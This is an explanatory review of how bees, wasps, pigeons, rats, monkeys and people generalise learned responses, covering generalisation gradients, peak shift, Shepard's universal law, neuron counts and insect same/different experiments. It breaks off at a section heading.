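# Generalisation in small and large animal brains, and whether intelligence rests on an old design that scales

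## What is generalisation, and how much do brains differ in size?

Generalisation is applying what was learned in one situation to a different one. Learning would be nearly useless without it, since a bee never sees a flower from the same angle in the same light twice. Psychologists have found it in animals whose brains have fewer than a million neurons (the cells that carry and process signals in a nervous system) and in animals whose brains have tens of billions. They disagree about how to interpret this. A bee and a monkey may generalise in the same way, with the monkey doing it better. If so, the basic design of intelligence could be very old, and a large brain could be an enlarged version of a small one. But two different processes could also be producing similar behaviour.

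### Four forms of generalisation

*Stimulus generalisation* means responding to a new stimulus because it resembles one already learned. A dog that has learned to come running when one biscuit tin rattles will also come running when another does. *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans* describes the usual laboratory version, which pairs a tone with an electric shock. The animal comes to fear the tone, and it also fears other tones to the extent that they sound like it. According to association theories, the trained tone activates a set of elements in the brain, which might encode its pitch, loudness or duration, and the shock links those elements to fear. A new tone activates some of the same elements and so produces some of the same fear. The *generalisation gradient* is the curve that shows how the strength of the response changes as stimuli differ more from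 the learned one.

Animals also sort new items into categories they have learned. A bird will eat a cherry without having tasted that one before, as *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* points out. The same paper cites an experiment in which pigeons learned to sort pictures by whether they showed a person, and then sorted pictures they had never seen. Other species have learned to categorise cars, chairs, paintings and cartoons, according to *Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli in rhesus macaques*, sometimes when the picture was visible for less than a tenth of a second. How far this differs from stimulus generalisation is debatable. People in photographs share no single colour or outline, but they may share enough small features for an animal to sort new pictures by their overlap with familiar ones.

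Overlap is a weaker explanation for how animals learn a *relational concept*, a rule about how things relate, whatever the things are. Suppose a dog always finds its ball under the taller of two boxes, and goes to the taller box again when both boxes are new. It may have learned to choose the taller box or to choose a particular height. If the training boxes were 20 and 40 centimetres high, experimenters can distinguish the two by offering new boxes of 40 and 80 centimetres. A dog that learned the height will go to the 40-centimetre box, while a dog that learned the relation will go to the 80-centimetre box. This is a *transfer test*, which uses stimuli that were absent from training. Experimenters usually give no reward in it, so that the animal cannot learn the answer during the test.

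Many animals prefer the absolute solution. Pepperberg (2020), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, reviews cases in which pigeons went by absolute brightness and rhesus monkeys by absolute brightness and size, although changing how the stimuli were presented could bring out some relational responding. After training on three sets of objects, however, her own Grey parrot, Alex, could name the colour of the bigger or smaller of two objects whose shape, colour and material were all new to him. When the two were the same size, he answered "none", though nobody had taught him to do so in that task. Alex had spoken labels for "bigger" and "smaller", and Pepperberg thinks these helped him show that he had the concept more than they helped him acquire it.

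Experimenters have used sameness more than any other relation. *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* describes the typical set-up, in which the animal sees two figures and presses one key if they are identical and another if they are not.

A fourth form of generalisation applies to whole problems. A dog that has worked out several kinds of garden latch will usually work out the next one sooner. Psychologists use the term *learning set* for this faster learning of each new problem after many of the same type. Researchers can look for it in an animal's second attempt at a new problem. The first attempt has to be a guess, but an animal that has learned how such problems work can use the result of that guess at once.

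The divisions are partly a matter of convenience, and other authors draw them differently. Some add associative concepts, in which an animal treats different things, such as the colour red and a vertical line, as equivalent because both require the same response. *Cleaner wrasse Labroides dimidiatus perform above chance in a “matching-to-sample” experiment* also lists analogy, which requires judging relations between relations.

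### Same in kind, different in degree

Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, quote the sentence with some discomfort, because it measures other animals by their similarity to humans. The claim is also narrower than its reputation suggests, because Darwin was comparing humans only with "the higher animals". Extending it to bees requires separate evidence.

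Two species differ in degree if they show the same pattern of performance but differ in speed, accuracy or limits. They differ in kind if one has a process that the other lacks. A single score is not enough to distinguish the two. If monkeys score 90 per cent on a test and pigeons score 70, the species could differ in degree or in kind.

Curves are more informative. Take a generalisation gradient that follows

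$$R(d) = a\,e^{-d/b}$$

where $R$ is the strength of the response, $d$ is the distance from the learned stimulus, $a$ is the response to the learned stimulus itself and $b$ sets how far the response spreads. If two species both fit this equation, one with $b = 1$ and the other with $b = 3$, they differ in degree: the shape is the same and a parameter has changed. If one species instead responds at full strength up to some boundary and not at all beyond it, no choice of $a$ and $b$ will turn one curve into the other, and a difference of kind becomes a live possibility.

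The curve's shape alone is still weak evidence, since many processes produce smooth curves. The test should therefore also check whether the two species respond alike to the same changes in the task. A longer wait between seeing an item and choosing its match should lower accuracy in both, and more training items should raise it. The *set-size function* plots accuracy on new items against the number of items used in training. A species that needs more items but ends up equally accurate differs in degree, while one that stays at chance however many items it gets looks different in kind. The second conclusion is less secure because nobody can try every number of items.

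Failures also need careful interpretation. The psychologist Euan Macphail argued in 1987 that non-human species do not differ in intelligence, and that apparent differences come from what he called contextual variables, such as how well an animal can see the stimuli or how much it wants the reward. Pepperberg partly agrees. Species look remarkably similar on basic tasks, such as telling more from less, and she would expect the remaining differences there to depend on context. On tasks that require an animal to choose which of several learned rules applies, she thinks the differences between species are real. She also notes that some birds excel at spatial learning but not at matching, which makes it hard to rank species on a single scale.

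Equal scores can be just as misleading, because animals can reach the same score in different ways. *Does quantity matter to a stingless bee?* discusses an experiment by MaBouDi and colleagues in which honeybees judged the number of items in a display. The bees inspected the items one after another, even when there were only a few and all were in view, whereas mammals take in small numbers at a glance. Adding items and timing the choice can reveal the difference, since inspection one by one should take longer with each extra item, while a glance should take about the same time for two as for three. This is why the second part of the test matters. According to the capuchin paper, it remains controversial whether different species use similar strategies even in same/different tasks.

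### Counting neurons

Brains differ enormously in size, and the neuron counts are less certain than they look. The most certain is for the nematode worm *C. elegans*, whose adult hermaphrodite has exactly 302 neurons, according to *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*. Two counts for the fruit fly disagree. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, traced 139,255 neurons in the brain of one adult female. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, estimated about 199,000 by breaking fly brains down into loose nuclei and counting samples under a microscope. Their separate counts for the parts of the brain add up to about 5 per cent more than their count for the whole, but an error of that size is too small to explain the difference between the two studies.

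A honeybee worker has about 810,000 neurons according to *Arthropod spatial cognition*, and 960,000 according to *The Bee as a Model to Investigate Brain and Behavioural Asymmetries*. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives an estimate of 28 billion for the chimpanzee.

The often-quoted figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is an average from four brains, all of men aged 50 to 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, used the original study's sample mean of 86.1 billion and standard deviation of 8.1 billion to calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 73 to 99 billion. A later study by another group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found a mean of 67 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the disagreement, but it matters little for comparisons across species, because even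 61 billion is more than twice the chimpanzee estimate and more than 60,000 times the honeybee's.

| Animal | Neurons | Status of the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete map, whole nervous system | *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | Map of one brain | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Fruit fly | about 199,000 | Estimate from samples | Raji and Potter |
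| Honeybee (worker) | 810,000 to 960,000 | Estimates | *Arthropod spatial cognition*; *The Bee as a Model to Investigate Brain and Behavioural Asymmetries* |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | Estimate | *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* |
| Human | 86 billion (61 to 99 billion) | Estimate | Goriely |

Bird and monkey brains fall in the wide gap in size between those of the honeybee and the chimpanzee. Pepperberg notes that parrots and members of the crow family have at least as many neurons in the forebrain as some primates with much larger brains.

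The table does not rank animals by intelligence. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure, but 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that is important for controlling movement. Among insects, honeybee drones have about 1,150,000 neurons, more than the workers, although the workers do the foraging. The extra neurons are mostly in the drones' optic lobes, which process vision. Barrett and Godfrey (2026), in *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*, counted about 1.44 million brain cells in females of a solitary desert bee, although that total includes cells that are not neurons. Some of the smallest wasps fly, mate and hunt for hosts with brains of about 10,000 cells or fewer.

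### Why "primitive" misleads

Every animal in such a table is alive today, so the table is not a history with the worm as the earliest stage and the human as the latest. Humans did not descend from bees or from any living fish. They share ancestors with both, and since each split the other lineage has been evolving for as long as ours. Leadbeater and Thornton treat each living species as the endpoint of its own line of evolution. *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates* puts humans at the top of its family tree of animals but warns against reading the tree as a scale of progress, because the same tree could be redrawn with any other species at the top.

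Even two insects can be distantly related. Raji and Potter cite an estimate that the lineages leading to fruit flies and malaria mosquitoes split about 260 million years ago. Brains first evolved around half a billion years ago.

A bee's small brain does not show that its way of learning is ancient. Biologists have to infer whether a trait is ancient from the family tree, by asking which living groups have it, which lack it, and whether inheritance from a common ancestor (homology) explains the pattern better than separate origins (convergence). Comparative psychologists have often skipped this step. Brodbeck and Brodbeck (2015), in *It's just evolution*, trace this complaint to Hodos and Campbell, who asked in 1969 why their field had no theory. Part of the problem was that researchers compared species for the sake of comparing, for instance by checking whether rats or pigeons show the same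 effects as people.

### Old, and able to scale

The idea that intelligence rests on an old design that improves when enlarged contains two claims, and either could be true without the other.

The design could be old and still not be what makes large brains clever. *Five Breakthroughs* describes the human brain's evolution as an ordered series of modifications, starting from the first animals with a left and a right side, in which new structures brought new abilities. If so, humans could share an ancient learning circuit with bees but owe most of their advantage to later additions. Enlarging a brain structure can also improve some abilities and not others. *Heliconius* butterflies have greatly expanded mushroom bodies, the paired structures in which insect brains link sensory signals to reward and punishment. Leadbeater and Thornton summarise work in which these butterflies had better long-term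 visual memory than their relatives but were no better at learning smells.

A design could also scale without being old. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reviews evidence that, in number of neurons, the human brain is a linearly scaled-up primate brain. Even if that is right and the extra neurons explain human abilities, the finding would apply only to a primate design. The same body of work found that even mammals share no single rule for how neuron number grows with brain size, since rodents, insectivores and primates each follow their own.

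Scaling is also compatible with several separate origins. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, describe a common view among comparative psychologists that general intelligence varies by degree across the tree of life and evolved independently in different lineages, much as wings did. Barton and Barrett reject this view. They hold that an animal's senses and movements are part of how it thinks, so similar behaviour in a bee and a monkey need not reflect one shared ability present in different amounts. If they are right, matching curves from two species are weaker evidence than they appear, because each curve also depends on the animal's particular eyes and body.

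## Do small and large brains generalise between similar things in the same way?

To measure a generalisation gradient, an experimenter trains an animal on one stimulus and then presents a graded series of others. Jenkins and Harrison did this with pigeons in 1960, and *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 1999) uses their experiment as one of its test cases. The pigeons could earn a reward by responding while a 1,000-hertz tone was playing, but not during silence. When Jenkins and Harrison played higher and lower tones, the birds responded less the further the pitch was from 1,000 hertz. They responded to the highest and lowest tones about as little as to silence.

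Very different animals show similar generalisation curves. In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed experiments on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans. They concluded that the patterns depend little on the animal group, the sense involved, whether the animal is feeding or finding its way, or whether it learned or inherited the response.

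The review distinguishes two main shapes of generalisation gradient. A change of pitch or colour moves activity from some sense cells to others while the total stays about the same, and the gradient then peaks close to the familiar stimulus. A change of intensity raises or lowers the total, and the gradient often has no peak. Huff, Sherman and Cohn trained some rats to respond to a noise of 78 decibels and ignore one of 87, and trained others to do the opposite. In both groups, responding rose from the unrewarded loudness to the rewarded one and tended to keep rising beyond it, so rats trained to respond to the quieter noise tended to respond even more to noises that were quieter still.

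### Peak shift

Something similar happens with colours if the animal has learned to avoid one of them. In 1959 Hanson rewarded pigeons for responding to a light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, a yellowish green, but not for responding to a light of another wavelength. When he tested the birds on a range of wavelengths, they responded most to one on the far side of 550 from the unrewarded light, an effect called *peak shift*. The closer the unrewarded light was to 550, the further the peak moved. Pigeons trained only with the 550-nanometre light showed no shift.

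Peak shift is useful for comparing species because it is an unusual mistake. The birds preferred a colour that had never earned them a reward to the one that had, which a simple memory of the rewarded colour cannot explain. Finding the same mistake in several species under the same conditions would be better evidence of a similar process than finding a smooth generalisation curve alone.

The weakest response should also shift, to a point beyond the unrewarded stimulus. This is hard to see because animals barely respond in that region anyway. In 1965, Guttman solved this problem by first rewarding pigeons for responding to 19 colours between 510 and 600 nanometres, which raised their responding across the whole range. He then stopped rewarding one colour while continuing to reward another only 10 nanometres away. The shift appeared, though the experiment used only six birds.

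Ghirlanda and Enquist see the same effect outside the laboratory. Young zebra finches learn to recognise the sexes from their parents' appearance. Males later prefer females whose beak colour differs from their mother's in the direction away from their father's.

### Overlapping activity

Ghirlanda and Enquist explain these results with a version of the shared-elements idea from association theory, in which the elements are receptors in the sense organs. If $a_i$ is the activity that stimulus $a$ produces in receptor $i$, and $b_i$ is the activity that stimulus $b$ produces there, the overlap is

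$$a \cdot b = \sum_i a_i b_i$$

A receptor adds to this sum only if both stimuli activate it, and it adds most if both activate it strongly.

A toy example shows how this produces a gradient. Each receptor in a row is tuned to one position on a colour scale. A colour drives its own receptor at full strength (1), the two neighbouring receptors at half strength (0.5) and the others not at all. Its overlap with itself is 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.5. The overlap is 1 with a colour one step away, 0.25 with a colour two steps away and zero beyond that. This peaked curve arises because each receptor responds to a range of colours, and did not have to be built into the model.

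To include an unrewarded colour, Ghirlanda and Enquist subtract the overlap with it from the overlap with the rewarded one. The higher the result, the more strongly the animal should respond. Here are the values for a rewarded colour at position 5:

| Colour tested | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unrewarded colour | 0.25 | 1 | **1.5** | 1 | 0.25 |
| Unrewarded colour at 7 | 0.25 | 1 | **1.25** | 0 | −1.25 |
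| Unrewarded colour at 6 | 0.25 | **0.75** | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |

When the unrewarded colour is at 6, the peak moves from the rewarded colour, at 5, to 4. The colour at 4 overlaps less with the rewarded colour, but it also overlaps much less with the unrewarded one. When the unrewarded colour is at 7, the peak stays at 5. The bottom row also shows Guttman's result, since the lowest value is at 7, one step beyond the unrewarded colour at 6.

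Overlap can also explain the effects of intensity. If a faint stimulus drives every receptor to 0.4 and a stronger one drives the same receptors to 0.8, the stronger stimulus overlaps with the faint one twice as much as the faint one overlaps with itself. An animal trained on the faint stimulus should therefore respond more to the strong one. Theories based purely on similarity have trouble explaining this, because no stimulus can be more similar to the faint one than the faint one itself.

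Ghirlanda and Enquist admit that the model fails for tilted lines. Lines at different angles overlap on the retina only near their centres, yet animals trained on one angle show much the same gradient as animals trained on a colour. The relevant overlap presumably arises deeper in the nervous system, where a brain can also change the amount of overlap. The insect mushroom body does this by letting only a few cells respond to each smell.

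Still, very little of this requires a large brain. The toy example needs only seven receptors and something that can add and subtract. If overlap explains generalisation, a honeybee has far more neurons than it needs to generalise between colours.

### Shepard's law

The overlap account describes a mechanism. The psychologist Roger Shepard asked instead what an animal ought to do when it meets something new. In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987) he proposed that generalisation falls off, to a good approximation, as

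$$g(d) = e^{-kd}$$

Here $g(d)$ is the probability that a response learned to one stimulus extends to another, $d$ is the psychological distance between the two (how different they seem to the animal), $k$ sets how steeply the curve falls, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. This is the curve used earlier to illustrate a difference of degree, with $a = 1$ and $k = 1/b$.

Shepard derived the law from a guess that any animal has to make. Suppose a bird eats a berry 10 millimetres across and finds it good. Berries within some range of sizes around 10 millimetres are good, but the bird does not know how wide the range is or where it begins. *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) calls this range a "consequential" region. The bird has to guess how likely a berry of another size is to fall inside it.

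If the range is 4 millimetres wide and is equally likely to start at any point that keeps 10 inside it, an 11-millimetre berry has a 0.75 chance of being good, a 13-millimetre berry has a 0.25 chance, and a 15-millimetre berry has none. When the width is known, the chance falls in a straight line as berries get larger. But the bird does not know the width. If it treats widths of 2, 4 and 8 millimetres as equally likely, the average chance is 0.71 for a berry 1 millimetre larger than the first, 0.29 for one 3 millimetres larger, 0.13 at 5 millimetres and 0.04 at 7. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, because only the widest range can include the larger berries.

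In general, if $p(s)$ is the probability density that the animal should give to a width $s$ after its first berry, then

$$g(d) = \int_d^{\infty} p(s)\left(1 - \frac{d}{s}\right) ds$$

With $p(s) = k^2 s\,e^{-ks}$, the integral is exactly $e^{-kd}$. The average width is $2/k$, so a small $k$ suits a world in which good things come in wide ranges. Other assumptions about the widths give curves close to exponential, which is why Shepard thought the law could hold so widely.

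Animals don't have to do this calculation. Shepard suggested that evolution had built the regularities of the world into how animals respond, which he called "evolutionary internalization". The law describes only the starting point. As the bird eats more berries, good and bad, Shepard and Kannappan expect its curve to move towards the true chance that a berry of each size is good.

### Testing the law on bees and people

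The law is hard to test because the distance $d$ is hard to measure. Physical units are unsuitable because, for example, two notes an octave apart sound more alike to a person than their frequencies would suggest (Thalmann and Schulz, 2025). Shepard instead worked out distances from behaviour, such as how often subjects confused two stimuli, using a procedure that places similar stimuli close together on a map. Ghirlanda and Enquist object that such a map depends on the same behaviour it should predict.

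Cheng (2000), in *Shepard's universal law supported by honeybees in spatial generalization*, avoided this by deriving his scales from theory. In these spatial experiments, bees learn to find a target near a landmark, and the experimenter then offers the target in other places. Cheng found that responding fell off exponentially with changes in distance from the landmark and with changes in direction. According to *The Universal law of generalisation* (2000), this was the only evidence from an invertebrate at the time. *Testing mathematical laws of behavior in the honey bee* reports that the prediction held in several studies of spatial generalisation, but those studies came from one researcher's programme and used one kind of task. Showing that bees follow the law for smells or colours would take separate experiments.

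The largest test on people used photographs. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) took 120 pictures each of animals, fruits and vegetables and collected 390,819 judgments from 2,406 participants in the United States. In a typical question, participants judged how likely the animal in one picture was to have a certain enzyme if the animal in another had it. The enzyme was fictitious, so participants could not rely on technical knowledge. The researchers then used the same kind of map as Shepard to convert the judgments into distances, and plotted generalisation against distance.

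The exponential curve fitted well after a correction for noise in the ratings, with an average correlation of 0.96 across these judgments and an older set of similarity ratings. On the uncorrected generalisation data, it explained 52 per cent of the variation for animals, 32 per cent for fruits and 20 per cent for vegetables. A straight line did almost as well, at 50, 30 and 18 per cent, though statistical comparisons favoured the exponential. A quadratic curve came within about one percentage point of the exponential. The results are decent evidence that human generalisation falls steeply and then flattens, but much weaker evidence that the curve is exactly exponential. Ghirlanda and Enquist's objection also applies here, because the distances came from the same judgments as the generalisation scores.

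In their own review, they found that a Gaussian, or bell curve, fits dimensions like colour and pitch better than Shepard's exponential. The Gaussian is higher close to the trained stimulus and lower far from it. Both $e^{-d}$ and the Gaussian $e^{-d^2}$ equal 0.37 at $d = 1$, but at $d = 0.1$ the exponential has fallen to 0.90 while the Gaussian is still at 0.99, and at $d = 2$ they are 0.14 and 0.02. Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of scale, because stretching the distance axis changes the shape of any curve. Small errors of perception would also round off the exponential's sharp peak. Whichever formula is right, a comparison between bees and people depends mostly on whether the same one fits both, and to test that, the experiments would have to measure distance in the same way.

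### What the width of a gradient means

Whether a wider gradient is better for an animal depends on whether similar things have the same consequences. Suppose two animals follow Shepard's law, one with $k = 0.5$ and the other with $k = 1$. The first animal's response falls to 0.61 at a distance of 1 and to 0.37 at a distance of 2. The second animal's falls to 0.37 and 0.14. If the things at a distance of 2 are also food, the first animal does better. If they are poisonous, the first animal is almost three times as likely as the second to eat them.

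The first animal's wider curve may come from poorer eyesight rather than a different way of generalising. If every difference looks half as large to it, it can follow the same rule as the second animal and still produce the wider curve, since $e^{-1 \times d/2}$ is the same as $e^{-0.5d}$. In the extreme case, a colour-blind animal has the widest possible gradient, responding equally to every colour of the same brightness because it cannot tell them apart. In Ghirlanda and Enquist's model, too, the width of the peak depends on how wide a range each receptor responds to. To interpret a width, an experimenter therefore has to measure separately how well the animal can discriminate.

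The width of the gradient also varies within a species. Marjieh and colleagues fitted curves with a steepness of about 1.5 for pictures of animals and 2.9 for pictures of vegetables, although each set had its own distance scale. According to Thalmann and Schulz, long practice with a set of stimuli makes people represent them more precisely, so the same physical difference seems larger. This narrows the gradient and improves generalisation near the boundary between two categories, where a small error puts an item in the wrong one.

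### Where humans differ

In people, a peak shift can also come from averaging participants who follow different rules. *Peak shift and rules in human generalization* (2018) reports two experiments with colours, one on judging causes and one on learned fear, that asked participants what rule they had followed. Their gradients closely matched the rules they gave. Suppose half the participants look for colours similar to the trained one, and respond at 1.0 to the trained colour, 0.9 to a colour one step bluer and 0.4 to a colour two steps bluer. The other half decide that bluer is better and respond to the same colours at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The averages are 0.8, 0.85 and 0.7, so the group's response peaks one step beyond the trained colour, although neither half's does.

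Thalmann and Schulz describe an experiment by Vermaercke and colleagues that separates the two ways of generalising more directly. Humans and rats learned to sort stimuli into two categories. In one version they could use a simple rule about a single feature, while in the other they had to combine two features. Both species learned both versions equally well. When new stimuli appeared, the rats did about as well on one version as on the other, but the humans did much worse on the version without a simple rule, because they had relied on rules even where rules fitted poorly.

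Humans, despite their larger brains, generalised less well than rats in this task, where relying on resemblance to the training items would have worked better. Both can generalise by similarity, but they responded differently to the same change in the task. People seem to have the ordinary generalisation gradient and also a habit of looking for rules, which sometimes interferes with it.

### Why the curves say little about ancestry

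Bees, pigeons and people may all produce such gradients because they inherited the ability from a common ancestor. The main objection is that almost anything that learns by similarity will produce them, including artificial networks, which share no ancestor with animals. In *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control* (1998), Ghirlanda and Enquist trained simple networks on the same tasks that experimenters had given to animals. The networks reproduced the generalisation gradients, the peak shifts and the effects of intensity. *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* describes another simple network, whose way of representing stimuli produces an approximately exponential gradient.

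Shepard's explanation leads to the same conclusion. If the law reflects how the world is arranged, natural selection could produce it in any lineage that lives in that world, however many times learning evolved. Cheng takes his honeybee results as a sign that the structure of the environment has shaped the minds of diverse animals. He notes in *Generalization and Tinbergen's four whys* (2002) that Shepard explains what an animal gains by generalising, which is a separate question from how the trait evolved. Matching gradients are about as likely whether bees and people inherited the process from a common ancestor or evolved it separately, so finding them is little evidence for either.

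Generalisation gradients and peak shifts suggest that animals with very different brains share at least one way of generalising, but they are not good evidence that the animals inherited it from a common ancestor. An animal that memorised exact stimuli would not respond to new ones at all, and one that always applied a sharp rule would show a sudden drop in responses instead of a gradual decline. The gradients and peak shifts count against both possibilities. Ghirlanda and Enquist's review offers a possible explanation for the similarity, that the curves come from general properties of nervous systems. Some of those properties could be inherited, but showing that requires evidence about details that similarity learning does not determine, such as which genes build the cells involved and how those cells connect.

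## Can insects apply an abstract rule to things they have never seen?

A bee that has found sugar on a blue flower will try a slightly different blue because similar stimuli overlap, but this overlap cannot explain how a bee could learn something from colours and then use it on black-and-white stripes. Blue is no more like vertical stripes than like horizontal ones, so an animal that generalised only by similarity would have to guess. Honeybees and paper wasps do better than chance when experimenters make this kind of switch, which suggests that insects can learn relational concepts, though it is much harder to work out which rule they have learned.

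### Matching in a Y-shaped maze

In 2001 Martin Giurfa, Shaowu Zhang and colleagues gave honeybees a delayed matching-to-sample task, in which the animal sees a sample and must then choose the item that matches it. Giurfa (2021) describes the set-up in *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*. Each bee flew into a Y-shaped maze to collect sugar water. At the entrance it passed a sample, such as a blue disc, which carried no reward. It then chose between one arm with a blue disc and another with a yellow disc, and only the blue disc led to sugar. When the sample was yellow, the yellow disc led to the sugar. The discs also swapped arms at random, so a bee that always chose blue or always turned left would be right only half the time.

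A second group did the same with vertical and horizontal gratings (patterns of parallel stripes). After 60 trials, the researchers gave each group the other group's stimuli. For example, bees that had only matched colours in the maze now passed a vertical grating at the entrance and had to choose between a vertical and a horizontal one. They preferred the matching grating, and bees trained on gratings likewise matched colours. In further experiments, bees transferred the rule between colours and smells, and others learned the opposite rule, choosing whichever item differed from the sample.

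*Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* describes the bees' transfer as perfect, presumably meaning that they did as well with new stimuli as with old ones, not that they made no mistakes. It adds that no non-human primate has carried a matching rule from one sense to another. It would be surprising if bees were better at this than monkeys, so the difference may come from the tests researchers have given them.

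### What a matching bee needs to know

Some critics attribute the bees' success to flower constancy, the habit of staying with one kind of flower while it keeps providing food. A bee that saw blue at the entrance might keep choosing blue. Giurfa replies that constancy depends on reward, and the sample at the entrance gave none. Constancy also doesn't explain how bees learned to choose the item that differed from the sample.

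Familiarity is a better candidate explanation. The bee may go to whichever item resembles what it saw a few seconds ago or, in the "different" version, to whichever does not. That rule works equally well for colours, gratings and smells, so a bee using it would pass all the transfer tests. It would have to choose quickly, though, because bees remembered the sample for only about five seconds when researchers lengthened the path between the sample and the choice.

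Giurfa argues that bees have concepts in the sense that they meet the criteria researchers use for vertebrates, whatever form the bees' knowledge takes, though he also describes a network model of the bee brain that reproduces the 2001 results. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* leaves open whether explaining such results requires a "matching concept" or only associations. The disagreement is partly about what "concept" means. A familiarity rule still relates an item to a memory, and a bee could not learn it by memorising blue and yellow. But the rule is much narrower than a person's idea of sameness, which applies as easily to two shoes seen together as to a shoe that matches one seen a moment ago.

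In 2015, Muszynski and Couvillon removed the need for memory by showing bees three coloured discs at once, two of them identical. Some bees learned to choose the odd disc and others learned to choose one of the matching pair, and both groups succeeded with new stimuli. Giurfa points out that these bees may have used number instead of sameness or difference, since there was one odd disc and two matching ones.

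The evidence from bumblebees is weaker. Brown and Sayde let a whole colony into the test arena and pooled the choices, and Giurfa objects that such data cannot show what any individual had learned. *Learned Use of Picture Cues by Bumblebees* reports a test of individuals, in which ten bees learned to look at a picture and then choose the matching object. Eight of them later had one attempt each with a new picture and a new object, and only two chose correctly. Eight choices are not many, but bees that applied a matching rule correctly three-quarters of the time would do this badly in fewer than one in 200 such tests. The bees seem to have learned which picture went with which object without learning a general matching rule, so success on a matching task does not by itself show that an insect has the rule.

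### Pairs of colours, faces and smells

Familiarity is less useful to an insect when both items are new and in view together. Weise, Ortiz and Tibbetts (2022), in *Paper wasps form abstract concept of 'same and different'*, gave such a task to the paper wasp *Polistes fuscatus*. They put each wasp in a small chamber with a pair of coloured patches on every wall. A wasp in the "same" group spent two minutes with mismatched pairs, such as yellow and blue, while the floor gave it a mild electric shock. It then spent two minutes without shocks in a chamber with matching pairs, such as green and green. The wasp went through four of these cycles with different colours.

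After a 45-minute rest, Weise and colleagues released the wasp in the middle of a short corridor, with a matching pair of colours at one end and a mismatched pair at the other, all new to the wasp. It made ten choices. Other wasps learned to prefer mismatched pairs, and some trained with photographs of wasp faces, which members of this species use to recognise one another. A second test used a different type of stimulus from the training: 13 wasps switched from colours to faces, 20 from colours to smells and 13 from faces to colours. The wasps learned the rule and applied it to new colours and faces, and to the new types of stimulus.

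The corridor floor also gave shocks, except in a safe zone at the correct end, so the wasps could have learned the answer during the test. Weise and colleagues checked this in two ways. Untrained wasps did no better than chance in the same corridor. Ten trained wasps took a colour test without shocks and still chose correctly more often than chance, even when only each wasp's first choice counted. The reported p-value for first choices is 0.002, which is what an exact two-sided test gives when all ten are right. This second check covered only colours, so it provides less support for the switch to smells.

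The wasps may have learned a rule about variety rather than sameness. A chamber with matching pairs is more uniform than one with mismatched pairs, so a wasp could learn that varied surroundings are dangerous. In the smell test, the "same" stimuli were single chemicals and the "different" ones were blends of two, so a wasp that avoided variety would have avoided the blends. Such a rule would still work across the senses, which similarity alone cannot provide, but it would not be quite the concept of sameness. With pairs, the two rules always lead to the same choice. A display of eight items with one mismatch would distinguish them, because it is nearly uniform but not all the same.

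### Above, below and different

Other experiments tested rules about position. In 2011 Avarguès-Weber and colleagues trained some honeybees to choose displays with a shape above a black cross, and others to choose displays with a shape below it. The bees still chose correctly when the shape was new. The researchers concluded that the bees had learned a spatial relation.

Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018), in *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, repeated the experiment and filmed every trial. They analysed 46 hours of video at an eighth of its normal speed. In about two-thirds of cases, the bee inspected the lower of the two items first, then usually went to a feeder without looking at the upper one. The lower item is enough to solve the task. When the bee has to find a shape above the cross, the lower item in the correct display is always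 the cross, and when it has to find a shape below the cross, the lower item is always something else. The bee therefore only has to tell a cross from anything else, which it can do even when the other shape is new.

The results were also less impressive than in 2011, when every bee reportedly learned. Eight of the 19 bees that Guiraud and colleagues included failed to reach even a lenient standard. The 11 learners each took the test with a new shape twice, and their first choice was correct in 14 of the 22 tests (63.6 per cent). Guiraud and colleagues count this as just better than chance, although 22 coin tosses would produce 14 or more heads about one time in seven. The evidence is stronger over the whole 45 seconds of each test, when 58.8 per cent of the learners' touches were on the correct feeder.

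One bee may have used a more sophisticated strategy. In nine of its last ten training visits, it chose the correct arm from the point where the maze divides, before inspecting either display closely. Guiraud and colleagues accept that this is consistent with the bee using a spatial concept, and that bees might change strategy with longer training. They also suggest filming pigeons, monkeys, and people given no verbal instructions, because large-brained animals may use the simpler strategy too.

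In 2012, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues trained bees on two rules at once. Each training display contained two different items, either one above the other or side by side. Half the bees earned sugar for choosing the vertical arrangement and half for choosing the horizontal one. One group trained with black-and-white patterns and another with coloured discs, and both were then tested with new items. The bees preferred new items in the arrangement that had earned them sugar. They also preferred displays with two different items to displays with the right arrangement but two identical items.

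In these tests the researchers put each display's centre of gravity (the average position of everything drawn on it) at the same point, so the bees could not use it as a shortcut. The overall outline still differed, tall for one arrangement and wide for the other, so a bee that had learned "tall" could pass the spatial part of the test. The preference for different items is harder to explain by outline, because a bee cannot tell from one item whether the other is identical. Guiraud and colleagues recommend studying the bees' sequence of decisions in other concept experiments too, which could show whether the bees inspect both items.

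### From known pairs to new ones

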